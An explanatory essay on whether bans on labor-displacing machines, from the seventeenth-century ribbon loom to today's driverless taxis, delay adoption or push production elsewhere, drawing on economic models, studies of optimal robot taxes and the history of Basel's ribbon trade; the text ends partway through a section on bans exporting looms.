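# Do bans on labor-displacing technology slow its adoption or relocate it?

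## What is a ban meant to protect jobs, and how can its effect be measured?

For about four centuries, governments, towns, guilds and unions have restricted machines to protect jobs. Their targets have ranged from the ribbon loom, which let one weaver make many ribbons at once, to today's driverless taxi. Supporters hope to keep people in work, or at least give them time to find something else. Critics argue that the machines are adopted anyway, and that where they can't be, the work moves to places that allow them. Some historical cases support each side, and telling them apart requires clear definitions and careful checking of dates.

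A labor-displacing technology is a machine or program that does paid work people used to do, so the same output needs fewer workers. Many new tools do not fit this definition. *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), from the Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, distinguishes automating technologies, which shift workers' tasks to machines or algorithms, from four other kinds: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, those that make machines better at tasks they already do, those that let new groups of workers take on expert tasks, and those that create new human tasks. The paper classifies only automation as clearly bad for the value of human skill.

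An employment-motivated ban is a legal or negotiated restriction on a labor-displacing technology, with the stated aim of protecting jobs. Stated aims are often mixed. Many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century because they feared social unrest, according to a column on the website of RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. They presumably expected the unrest to come from weavers who lost their work. Proposals to slow or stage the development or deployment of AI by rule or agreement (AI pacing proposals) are usually based on safety, so they fall outside this definition. But firms can respond to them in much the same ways, so the record of job-protecting bans is relevant to them.

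### The forms a restriction takes

The simplest form is a prohibition of use, like the city loom bans. Refusing permits has the same effect and draws less public attention. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* describes how Francis I of Austria blocked the construction of new factories in Vienna in the early nineteenth century and also banned the import of new technology. More recently, the Massachusetts governor's office planned to legalize driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after objections from labor leaders, including those of a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*). The state didn't need to pass a ban because the existing law already kept these services out.

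A mandatory-worker rule allows the machine but requires a person to be present or employed alongside it. In September 2026 members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that every driverless taxi carry a "human monitor" behind the wheel, paid at least the minimum wage. Sponsors cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company then testing cars in the city, called the plan "a de facto ban". The economics support that description, though Waymo had an obvious interest in making it. A driverless taxi saves money mainly by doing without a driver, and the rule would have restored the cost of a wage. The council passed the ordinance and the mayor vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote in October, according to CBS News'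 *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

A capacity cap allows a technology but limits how many units can operate. A bill in Washington, D.C. would have allowed each operator 200 driverless vehicles, with a citywide limit of 800. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, estimated that charging, cleaning and repairs might keep a third or more of a fleet off the road at any time, leaving around 530 cars in service citywide. An earlier draft let the city's transportation department raise the cap on its own, but the revised bill required a new law to raise it. Two days after Rogers wrote, a council committee killed the bill, according to Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Whether the cap counts as a restriction depends on the baseline, since it would have allowed fewer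 vehicles than open entry but more than the city's eventual refusal.

Two other kinds of ban apply to goods. A law can reserve products for hand producers, as India has done for some handloom cloth, and leave machines legal for everything else. Or it can ban the sale of machine-made goods, including those made elsewhere. If a town only bans its own weavers from using the ribbon loom, a merchant can still buy machine-made ribbon in the next town and sell it at home.

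### What can happen afterwards

A restriction can delay firms' adoption of a machine. It can push production, investment or development to a place that allows the technology. People in the restricted place can also evade it, using the machine in breach of the rule or through a gap in it. Or the restriction can have no effect, because firms did not want the machine yet.

That last possibility is why the term "binding ban" is needed. It means a ban that stops something firms would otherwise have done at that time, so a ban can bind in one year and not in another. Rogers estimated that paid driverless rides in Washington would probably not have begun before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026. The city would first have had to fund it, Congress would have had 30 days to review it, and the agency would have needed months to open applications. Each company would then have had to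 complete at least 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles of local testing. Compared with passing the bill, the committee's vote therefore changed almost nothing about 2027, and any effect it has will start later.

One ban can produce several of these outcomes at once, because firms differ. Under a loom ban, for example, one workshop might wait, another might move across the border, and a third might keep using the loom in secret. Whether a firm can move depends on the work. Place-bound work, such as a taxi ride, has to happen where the customer is. Tradable output is goods or services that firms can produce in one place and sell in another. Most businesses involve both. A ride across Minneapolis has to happen there, but the software behind it already comes from elsewhere. Council member Jamal Osman complained to MPR News that money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley".

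### Two questions that people merge

The effect of a ban can be measured by whether the machine spread more slowly or by whether the protected workers kept their jobs. People arguing about bans often treat these as the same, but slower adoption is weak evidence that jobs were saved. A town can keep out every ribbon loom and its weavers can still lose their jobs if customers buy ribbon elsewhere. Job losses can also be small in a town that fails to keep the looms out, if cheap ribbon sells in much larger quantities or new work turns up.

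*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of how automation affects employment. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital, and this displacement effect always lowers the share of income that goes to workers. New tasks in which people do better than machines raise that share, which is called the reinstatement effect. Total employment depends on the balance of the two effects and on how much demand grows, so it can't be determined from the number of machines alone.

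Workers leaving an industry can also cause it to mechanize. American farms had 11.67 million full-time-equivalent workers in 1910 and 5.97 million in 1960, and tractors replaced horses over the same period. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* finds that rising farm wages were a main reason farmers bought tractors. To the extent that better-paid work elsewhere raised those wages, the workers' departure was a cause of tractor adoption and not only a result of it.

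### Measuring delay

The adoption lag is the number of years by which a restricted place trails a comparable unrestricted one in using a technology. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measure lags against the United States. If a country has a certain level of use per person in year *t*, and the United States last had that level in year τ, the lag is *t* − τ. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's stock of personal computers in 2002 matched the American level of 1989, a lag of 13 years. When τ falls between two data points, they interpolate. In a hypothetical case where the reference country had 80 units in 1940 and 100 in 1950, a country with 90 units in 1990 matches the 1945 level and trails by 45 years. The method needs a long record only for the reference country, which makes it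 useful for studying historical bans.

Economists usually picture the spread itself as an S-shaped curve, slow among the first users, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts come in. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write it as

Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

where Y is the share of potential users who have the technology in year *t*, δ₁ is the ceiling, δ₃ the speed, and δ₂ slides the curve along the calendar. Use reaches half the ceiling at t = −δ₂/δ₃. The forms of restriction map onto this fairly well. A prohibition that a government later lifts pushes the curve to the right. A permanent cap lowers the ceiling. A mandatory-worker rule makes the machine less profitable, so it probably lowers both the speed and the ceiling, and a historian who looks only for a shift in dates will miss part of its effect.

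Long adoption lags are normal even without a ban. Across 31 technologies and 139 countries, Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those since 2000. Comin and colleagues find that lags in technology closely track lags in income. So if a place with a ban adopted a technology late, that is weak evidence that the ban delayed it. The useful measure is how much later it adopted the technology than a place of similar wealth, wages and industry that had no ban.

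### An invented example

Suppose several towns weave ribbon for one market, and one of them bans a new loom. Half the firms in the other towns use the loom after 10 years, compared with 25 years in the town with the ban. Meanwhile, that town's share of ribbon sales falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

Adoption lagged by 15 years, so the ban caused delay. The loss of 30 points of market share suggests that it also caused relocation, though both numbers are somewhat misleading.

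If the town had 40 firms of equal size at the start of the 15 years and now has 10, five of which own looms, then half the firms own looms. But that share would have risen largely because 30 firms closed as the hand workshops went out of business, since only five firms adopted looms.

Relocation also speeds up the loom's adoption across the whole market. If every firm in the open towns has a loom by year 25, looms make 95 percent of all ribbon sold (all of the open towns' 90 percent, plus half of the restricted town's 10). If the restricted town had kept its 40 percent of sales, the figure would be 80. The ban slowed adoption inside the town, but customers moving to the open towns offset most of that delay in the market as a whole.

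To see the effect on jobs, suppose the town starts with 400 weavers, a loom cuts the labor per ribbon to a quarter, and total sales across all towns stay constant. Without a ban, half the town's firms have looms by year 10 and the town employs 250 weavers. By year 25 all the firms have looms and 100 weavers remain. With the ban, suppose no firm has a loom by year 10 and the town's share of sales has slipped only from 40 to 35 percent, so it employs 350 weavers. By year 25 it has a quarter of its old sales, looms make half of what is left, and it employs about 62. The ban saves 100 jobs in year 10 but leaves the town with nearly 40 fewer in year 25, so measuring its effect in only one of those years would be misleading.

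Even the 30-point drop needs checking against a comparable place. If an open town in a similar spot lost a quarter of its sales share because buyers had shifted to a distant port, the restricted town would probably have dropped from 40 to 30 percent without the ban, and the ban accounts for only 20 points. When output is tradable, the ban also affects the comparison towns, because sales that leave the restricted town go to the open ones. The open towns' share rises from 60 to 90 percent, so the gap between the two groups widens by 60 points although only 30 points of sales moved. Work that must be done locally mostly avoids this problem, which is one reason taxi rules are easier to study than cloth rules.

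### Three traps

Adoption may be low under a ban because the technology isn't ready, in which case the ban stops nothing. Whether driverless cars are ready depends on their level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the person drives, at Level 1 the system helps with speed or steering, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over on request. At Level 4 it does all the driving within set limits, such as one city's streets, and deals with its own failures "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene", as Connected Automated Driving's *Level 4* (2025) puts it. Level 5 would drive anywhere a skilled person could, and a ban on it would not yet affect anyone.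 The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. A driverless vehicle here means Level 4, the level of Waymo's robotaxis.

Where labor is cheap, firms may not have adopted a machine even without a ban. If a machine costs 30 a day and replaces two workers, no firm buys it where a worker earns 10 a day, but every firm wants it where a worker earns 20. A ban affects adoption only in the second case. This matters for India, whose government has refused driverless cars to protect drivers' jobs. About 15 million people there, 3 percent of the workforce, drive two-, three- and four-wheelers commercially, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief from the legislative research group PRS India, and a robotaxi has to undercut what they earn.

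The spread of tractors in the United States, which had no ban, shows both problems. Historians long thought American farmers were oddly slow to buy them. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model with no learning costs and no difficulty renting a machine, using actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960. The model reproduced the S-curve of tractor adoption. Tractors kept improving, and farm wages, flat until about 1930, halved in the early thirties and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Paying people to work behind horses became unprofitable only then.

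If one state had banned tractors in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1940, its records would show few tractors for twenty years and a surge right after repeal. The ban would seem to have delayed adoption by two decades, but adoption in a neighboring state with no ban would have followed nearly the same curve.

The repeal date in that story is also a problem for measurement, because governments tend to drop a ban when it starts to cost most. *Unnatural Experiments?*, a study of policy differences between US states, argues more generally that if lawmakers respond to local conditions, a researcher has to control for those conditions before attributing later changes to the policy. For bans, the bias runs in two directions. A comparison of the periods before and after repeal measures the ban when it costs most, and so exaggerates its effect in earlier years. Bans that survive for generations are disproportionately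 those that never hindered anyone, which makes long-lived bans look less costly than bans in general. The start date needs the same care. Massachusetts kept driverless taxis out because its drivers had a strong union, and a place with a strong drivers' union might well have adopted robotaxis slowly under any law.

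## When does economic theory predict delay, and when relocation?

A ban makes production more expensive in one place, and a firm's response depends on how that extra expense compares with the expense of leaving. Suppose a machine saves *s* on each unit. Serving the home market from outside costs an extra *t* per unit, mostly freight. Moving costs *m* per unit, which is the one-time expense of relocating divided by the number of units the firm expects to make afterwards. A firm that leaves gains *s* and pays *t* + *m*, so a home ban holds production in place only when

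s < t + m

Suppose a dozen yards of ribbon cost 12 pence to weave by hand and 7 on a loom, so the saving *s* is 5 pence. Carting the ribbon back from the next town costs 1 penny per dozen, and moving the workshop there costs another 1. A weaver who leaves is 3 pence better off on every dozen, so the town that banned the loom loses its workshops. Now suppose a taxi ride costs $14 with a driver and $6 without one. The saving is $8, but the work must be done where the passenger is, so the transport cost *t* is in effect infinite, and the ban keeps drivers at work however good the machine gets.

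Most of the uncertainty is in *m*, because it depends on how long firms expect the ban to last. If moving would cost the workshop 600 pence and it sells 100 dozen a year, *m* is 6 for a ban it expects to last one year and 0.6 for one it expects to last ten (ignoring interest). With *s* at 5 and *t* at 1, the workshop waits out the short ban and leaves under the long one. A temporary ban can therefore keep production that a permanent ban would drive away, as long as firms believe it is temporary.

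Firms already outside the town don't have to pay *m*. If the loom saves only 1.5 pence, the town's own weavers stay, since moving would cost them 2. But a workshop in the next town that already owns looms can deliver ribbon for half a penny less than they can, so they lose sales to it. Where outside rivals exist, a ban therefore protects jobs only while *s* is below *t*.

Machines also improve. Suppose the loom saves 0.8 pence in the year of the ban and the saving grows by 10 percent a year. For two years outside rivals can't undercut the town. In the third year the saving passes 1 penny and customers start to leave. In the tenth it passes 2 pence and the workshops leave too.

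### Import bans, evasion and joint bans

A town can respond by banning loom-woven ribbon as well as looms. This raises *t*, because outside ribbon must now be smuggled in. If smuggling adds 4 pence, *t* + *m* rises to 6 and moving is no longer profitable. The weavers may then break the rule at home. The expected cost of evasion is the chance of getting caught times the fine, plus the cost of hiding the machine. If each dozen carries a 1 in 10 chance of a 20-pence fine and hiding the machine adds a penny, evasion costs 3 pence and saves 5. So hand weaving survives only if *s* is smaller than both *t* + *m* and the cost of evasion.

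| Case (invented figures) | Saving, *s* | Cost of leaving, *t* + *m* | Cost of evading | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon, ban on looms only | 5 | 2 | 3 | Moves |
| Ribbon, ban on looms and on loom-woven imports | 5 | 6 | 3 | Hides a loom |
| The same, with three times the chance of getting caught | 5 | 6 | 7 | Weaves by hand |
| Taxi ride, ban on driverless cars | 8 | Infinite | 40 | Keeps the driver |

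Import bans have two drawbacks even when officials enforce them well. Domestic buyers pay 12 pence for ribbon they could have bought for 8. The ban also doesn't protect sales abroad, so a town that exports nine tenths of its ribbon can protect only the tenth it sells at home.

Several places can also ban the machine together. Suppose ten towns do so, each buying 100 dozen ribbons a year, and all other producers are too far away to undercut them. A town that breaks the agreement can sell to the other nine. If the loom saves 3 pence a dozen, the defector earns 2 pence on each of those 900 dozen after freight and 3 on each of its own 100, or 2,100 pence in total. If the loom saves 5 pence, the total is 4,100, so a saving two thirds larger nearly doubles the gain from defecting. Adding members leaves fewer places for production to move to, but it also raises the gain from defecting, which reaches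 8,100 pence with twenty towns and a 5-pence saving. The other towns can cut that gain to the 500 pence the defector saves on its own customers by refusing its ribbon, but only if they can tell it from the handmade kind.

According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), data-center taxes also give firms a reason to move computation to another state or country, and coordinated taxes would reduce this relocation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow negotiations, lost sovereignty and less room for governments to experiment as drawbacks of coordination.

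### How a ban can slow invention elsewhere

The argument so far assumes that the machine exists whatever the town does. But someone has to pay to develop it, and a ban in a large market can make that a bad investment. Suppose a machine costs 100 to develop, and its developer expects to earn 70 in one large country and 50 everywhere else. With all markets open, the developer expects 120 and goes ahead. If the large country bans the machine, the developer expects only 50 and gives up, so places with no ban don't get the machine either. If a small country worth 5 bans it instead, the developer still expects 115 and goes ahead.

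A large country's ban on a technology shrinks the reward for inventing it only when the ban also covers imports made with the technology, or when the work can't move. If the country bans looms but goes on buying loom-woven ribbon, workshops elsewhere buy more looms to supply it, and the loom maker loses little. Taxi rides can't be imported, so a large country that bans driverless cars takes all its rides out of the developer's market.

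Machines also get cheaper as more are sold, because producers learn from making them. If costs fall by 20 percent each time total output to date doubles, a ban that halves that total leaves the machine 25 percent more expensive than it would have been. This would slow adoption even in places that never restricted it.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1992) makes a broader version of this argument in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*. He argues that strong resistance obstructs new ideas and also discourages people from having them. He gives no estimate of the size of this effect, which would be hard to measure because researchers would have to count machines that nobody built.

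### Who blocks machines, and when they win

Places that ban machines differ from places that don't, and those differences affect what the ban achieves. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, argues that resistance is usually rational, because people whose skills or equipment suit only the old method lose when the new one arrives. They would lose in the market, so they have to resist outside it, through licensing, safety rules, tariffs, strikes or arson. Mokyr also thinks some resistance is useful, because most new ideas are bad and a society that tried all of them would waste a great deal.

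According to Mokyr's earlier paper, whether resisters win depends partly on how much they stand to lose and partly on how well each side can organize. Consumers usually gain from a machine, but each gains too little to campaign for it. Workers in a trade have a large advantage if they live close together and have fought for other things before. Much also depends on which side the government takes, and British governments consistently backed the innovators during the Industrial Revolution. In England's western counties, workers organized well enough to stop the machine, but the local industry declined and they lost the work anyway, as the arithmetic predicts for cloth.

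Other economists put more weight on legal privilege. In *Barriers to Riches* (2000), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott blame slow adoption on monopoly rights, meaning state protection of a group's control over how a job is done. Such a group can refuse a better method because no newcomer may enter the trade and use it. The protection has to cover sales as well as production, or outside firms will undercut the group.

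In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why a ruler would ban a technology when he could allow it and tax the gains. They answer that people who lose only income rarely have the power to stop a technology, and that those who do stop it are powerful people who fear losing that power. So if a ruler bans factories from the capital because he fears crowds of workers, the ban succeeds when the factories move elsewhere, even if it saves no jobs.

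Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente argue in a VoxEU column that guilds could block a machine only in medium-sized markets. Suppose a machine costs 100 to develop and saves 1 per unit, and defeating the guild would cost the firm another 200. In a market of 80 units, the machine would lose money, so the firm wouldn't adopt it even without a guild. At 250 units it would earn 150, less than the cost of defeating the guild, so the guild blocks it. At 400 units it would earn 300, so the firm fights the guild and wins.

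Their evidence comes from 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, where guilds were most common in mid-sized cities. This fits the theory, but a guild's presence doesn't show that it blocked anything, and a city's population is a loose measure of the market for goods that merchants could sell elsewhere. A later paper by the two economists with the historian Avner Greif shifts the emphasis from market size to competition between towns. A guild controls only one town, so it loses power when *t* falls and buyers can more easily get the same goods from a neighboring town.

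### An estimate of how much lobbies delay

Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tried to measure blocking across many countries. They begin with a model in which the seller of an old technology can pay legislators to regulate a new one before it arrives. Legislators value each period in office at *b*. Regulation costs them *S*, the trouble of getting around courts and other institutions, and in a democracy it cuts the weight they can put on the next two periods from 1 to β, because voters may remove them. They regulate only if the payment *C* is large enough:

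C ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

If *b* is 10, β is 0.8 and *S* is 3, the legislators want at least 7. Where rulers face no elections and courts are weak, β is 1, *S* might be 1, and the price is 1. The seller pays if another period of selling the old technology is worth more than the price. The new technology must also be only modestly better, because customers would switch to a far better one despite the regulation. And the seller needs profits to pay with, which are more likely if high fixed costs keep competitors out.

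If the model is right, institutions that make lobbying cheap should slow the telephone, which competed with the telegraph, much more than the personal computer, which had no close rival. To test this, Comin and Hobijn collected data on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries from 1788 to 2001 and sorted the technologies by how far each surpassed its predecessor. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. The telephone cut the time for typical tasks by less than a factor of three.

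They then estimated how strongly the use of each technology correlated with four features of government: democracy, military rule, effective courts, and a legislature free of checks from above. They controlled for income, schooling, electricity production and each technology's usual path. All four features mattered significantly more for technologies with a close predecessor. Democracy and effective courts sped up the adoption of these technologies, while military rule and an unchecked legislature slowed it. By their calculation, lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in the use of these technologies after removing each one's usual path. The published version (2009) reports the same pattern.

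The design deals well with one common problem. Rich, well-run countries adopt everything sooner, but that doesn't explain why good courts would speed the adoption of telephones more than that of computers. But Comin and Hobijn never observe any lobbying, so they count as lobbying anything else that affects the two groups of technologies differently. They also apply a score for courts from the early 1980s to two centuries of data. When they rely only on changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and lose statistical significance, though the effect of an unchecked legislature survives. The estimate of one half is probably too high.

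The study also can't separate delay from relocation. It measures how much each country used a technology, so a country whose producers waited looks the same as one whose producers left. Many of the lobbyists it covers were firms protecting profits, and few of the barriers were bans meant to save jobs.

Their example of Chinese railroads is closer to a pure case of delay, because a railroad has to run where the passengers and coal are. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal, fought the railroads, and the state refused permits. By 1899 China had 829 kilometers of track. Japan had reached that length 10 years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier. Spain and Portugal were about as undemocratic as China for much of the period, but they had no canal interests to oppose railroads. China was also much poorer, so some of the gap would probably have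 existed without any resistance.

### The case for slowing a machine on purpose

The models above treat resistance mainly as a way for a few people to protect themselves at everyone else's expense. Other economists have asked whether a government that cared about everyone would also slow the adoption of new machines, and several conclude that it would, usually slightly and for a limited time.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume two kinds of work, routine and non-routine. People choose one before starting their careers and can't switch later. Robots replace routine workers, help non-routine workers, and get cheaper over time. The government sees what people earn but not which kind of work they do, so it can't send money only to routine workers. A tax on robots raises routine wages relative to other wages, which makes it cheaper to help routine workers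 through the ordinary tax system.

The 2020 version of the paper puts the optimal robot tax at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. The tax then falls to zero, because everyone who chose routine work before the policy began will have retired. The government must commit to this schedule, because officials in every later decade would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of that time. If young people expected that, more of them would choose routine jobs.

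Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how factories work. In their model, the government can tax both income and the new technology, which may be either robots or imports. They show that the best technology tax depends mainly on how much the technology changes wages at each level of the income distribution, which other economists have already estimated. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports their published figures for the best tax as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for trade. The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

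*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi 2024) gives a different reason to slow automation. Displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. They lose wages early, when they most need money, while most of the gains from automation come later. Suppose automating a task costs its workers 100 now and produces 130 nine years later. At 2 percent interest, the later sum is worth about 109 today, so the firm goes ahead. To a worker who would pay 10 percent to borrow, it is worth only about 55. Automating at the firm's preferred speed is then wasteful even if the worker eventually receives the whole gain. The working-paper version estimated that the best policy would raise welfare by 4 percent, a figure the published abstract omits. It also found that slowing automation still helped when the government offered generous social insurance.

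None of these results accounts for firms that leave. Guerreiro and colleagues, and Beraja and Zorzi, model a single economy. Costinot and Werning include trade, but they calculate the robot tax and the trade tax separately, so neither figure counts production that a robot tax might push abroad. The omission probably matters little for taxes this small. If robots make up a tenth of a factory's costs, a 3.7 percent tax on them raises total costs by 0.37 percent, which is less than the freight on most goods. A ban removes the whole saving *s*, so these models support a ban much less than a tax.

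### What the 2026 models add

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati 2026) models automation that reaches the same final level at two speeds. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that level in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast case. Displaced workers need retraining, but at most 2.625 percent of the workforce can be retrained each year, which matches the peak rate of job loss in the slow case. In the fast case, a queue forms, wages fall temporarily in the jobs that take displaced workers, and some workers give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force permanently is 8 percent in the slow case and 26 percent in the fast case.

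The fast path can still be worthwhile. In Levy Yeyati's accounting, it breaks even on welfare if AI raises labor productivity by a total of 7.2 percent over the rest of the transition, and on market output if the gain is 12 percent. The welfare threshold drops slightly if retraining places are extremely scarce, because many workers would then give up under the slow path too.

The model takes the speed of adoption as given in a single economy, so it can't show whether a ban would produce the slower path, but it does suggest which kinds of ban could help. Workers are hurt when many of them lose their jobs at once. A ban that is later repealed postpones the wave of job losses without flattening it, and the wave may be steeper if firms used the ban to prepare. The delay helps if the government uses the time to add training places, or if older workers retire in the meantime. A cap on adoption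 that rises a little each year comes closer to the path that is best in the model.

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can automate more than is good for themselves. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same customers, and laying off one group of workers saves a firm 30 but cuts those workers' spending by 50. The firm loses only a tenth of that spending, so it gains 25. If all ten do the same, each saves 30 but loses 50. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation fixes this, while retraining, a universal basic income and taxes on capital income don't. Their argument depends on firms selling to the people they lay off. A town that exports nearly all its output loses few customers when its workers lose their wages, so it has much less to gain from holding back.

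According to *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Rapid progress in AI could soon cause this.

### A planner who cares only about wages

In all these models, people still have jobs at the end of the transition. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider a case where AI eventually does every task that people can do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), which takes 20 years in their baseline. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete because workers crowd into the few tasks that are left. Investment in machines pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

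Korinek and Suh then give a government control over the pace of automation and have it maximize the long-run growth of wages. The best constant rate is

(1 − σ)(A − ρ − δ)/η

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, *A* is productivity, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is their aversion to risk. With the values in the paper's simulations (σ = 0.5, *A* = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1, η = 2), the answer is 0.09. The government lets machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each period.

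The government's limit on automation has no effect up to period 14, because technology isn't advancing faster than the government wants. After that the government holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced.

That is an enormous loss, and whether it is worth accepting depends on who owns the machines. The household in this model earns wages and owns capital, so a government that cared about the household's total income would have no reason to stop automation. The policy makes sense only if most people own little capital and the government can't or won't redistribute the gains.

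The model also has no second country. If another country allowed full automation, producers could recover the lost output by moving there. In the ribbon example, a joint ban grew harder to hold as the loom improved. Here, the gain from moving grows until it is nearly everything the economy could produce. Other countries would gain little by staying out of an agreement in the early periods, so it would be easy to keep. They would gain far more after period 14, when the limit begins to protect wages.

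## What happened to machines banned or resisted before 1900?

Most of the machines that governments and workers fought before 1900 made ribbon, cloth or yarn. These goods are tradable, so the arithmetic in the last section implies that a local ban would mostly move the work elsewhere. This is roughly what happened with the ribbon loom, the best-documented machine. The evidence on other machines is more mixed, and in southern England riots seem to have kept the threshing machine away for a generation without any ban.

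### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom, which the English called the Dutch or engine loom, was up to eight times as productive as a hand loom, according to Epstein's *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998). The authorities in Danzig suppressed it around 1579, a Dutch inventor or importer patented it in 1604, and London weavers had it by about 1614. So the Danzig ban delayed the loom's arrival in Holland by at most 25 years, and may have had no effect there.

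The story in popular histories that the Danzig council had the inventor drowned, or in some versions strangled, is probably a legend. An Italian writer printed it in 1636, about half a century after the supposed murder, and later authors, including Karl Marx, repeated it.

The Dutch authorities tightly limited the use of the ribbon loom and forbade its export, the historian Susanna Burghartz writes in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a chapter of a history of Basel. Basel was a Swiss city-republic on the edge of the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, and it was outside the emperor's jurisdiction. In early 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann, a young Basel merchant who had been staying with relatives in Amsterdam, smuggled a loom home from Haarlem. One person could weave up to sixteen ribbons on it at once. The Basel Historical Museum instead describes Hoffmann as a Haarlem wool weaver who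 designed the loom. Burghartz's version is more detailed and fits the Dutch export ban, so it is probably the better one.

Hoffmann still needed permission to use the loom, and he persuaded the city council to give it. By 1670 Basel had 22 of the new looms, and the guild of silk-ribbon weavers complained. The weavers feared both the competition and the possibility that the Empire would ban all Basel ribbon as shoddy, which would close the German market to hand weavers too. The council sided with the merchants who owned the looms, partly because it expected exports to grow and partly because the merchants had offered to pay a new export tax on the looms' output. Basel's council thus chose the tax from Acemoglu and Robinson's two options, a ban or a tax.

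By 1685 an imperial decree had banned the sale of goods made on ribbon looms. But Basel had 222 of the looms by 1690, ten times as many as in 1670, so the decree can't have closed the German market. The trimmings makers of Augsburg got the emperor to renew the ban in 1719, which also suggests that the first one had not kept machine-made ribbon out of the Empire.

Basel's merchant board predicted that the renewed ban would cause several thousand people in the city and its villages to starve. Envoys to the imperial court in Vienna achieved little, so the city made a fairly cheap deal with Frankfurt that let its merchants keep their access to the trade fair there. The Empire's ban covered hundreds of territories, but the city needed only one important market to stay open. By 1786 Basel had 2,206 looms.

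The bans may still have slowed Basel's growth. The number of looms took 20 years to grow tenfold before 1690 and 96 years to grow tenfold again. Basel's trade barely increased in the first two decades of the eighteenth century. Europe was at war for most of that time, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the bans caused.

There is good evidence that ribbon-making became concentrated in Basel, which allowed the loom, but weaker evidence that bans elsewhere caused this. Basel had merchants with capital and plenty of cheap rural labor, and France was obstructing the merchants' older trade in Paris fashions, which gave them a reason to start producing their own goods. Krefeld, which also became a leading ribbon center, was inside the Empire, so imperial law did not drive the whole industry out. The Dutch limits seem to have done more harm to local producers. They had the loom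 about sixty years before Basel did, yet the mass market went to Basel, Krefeld and later Coventry.

Basel gained the industry, but this did not protect its hand weavers. The merchants owned the looms and sent them out to villagers, who wove at home for piece rates. By the end of the eighteenth century, about twenty merchants employed thousands of these home workers, and much of the city's population had gained little purchasing power.

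France's ban on making printed cotton had similar effects. The ban covered a product rather than a labor-saving machine, but it had a similar purpose, to protect French silk and wool makers. Many printers were Protestants who left after 1685, when France stopped tolerating their religion, and set up in Geneva and western Switzerland. In 1746 four young businessmen opened a print works in Mulhouse, then a small republic outside France. France lifted the ban in 1759, and within a few years Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, whose father had worked for a Basel printer, was running a very large works near Versailles. The ban delayed the industry inside France until soon after 1759 and helped France's neighbors get started, although religious persecution also drove the printers out.

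### Bans on exporting the machine

Once Basel had the ribbon loom, it tried to keep others from getting it. In 1722 the council banned the export of looms from its countryside but let the city's own merchants take looms to their branches elsewhere. In 1737 it forbade subjects who worked for the city's manufacturers to take jobs abroad, under threat of losing their residence rights and property. It later offered rewards for informing on recruiters.

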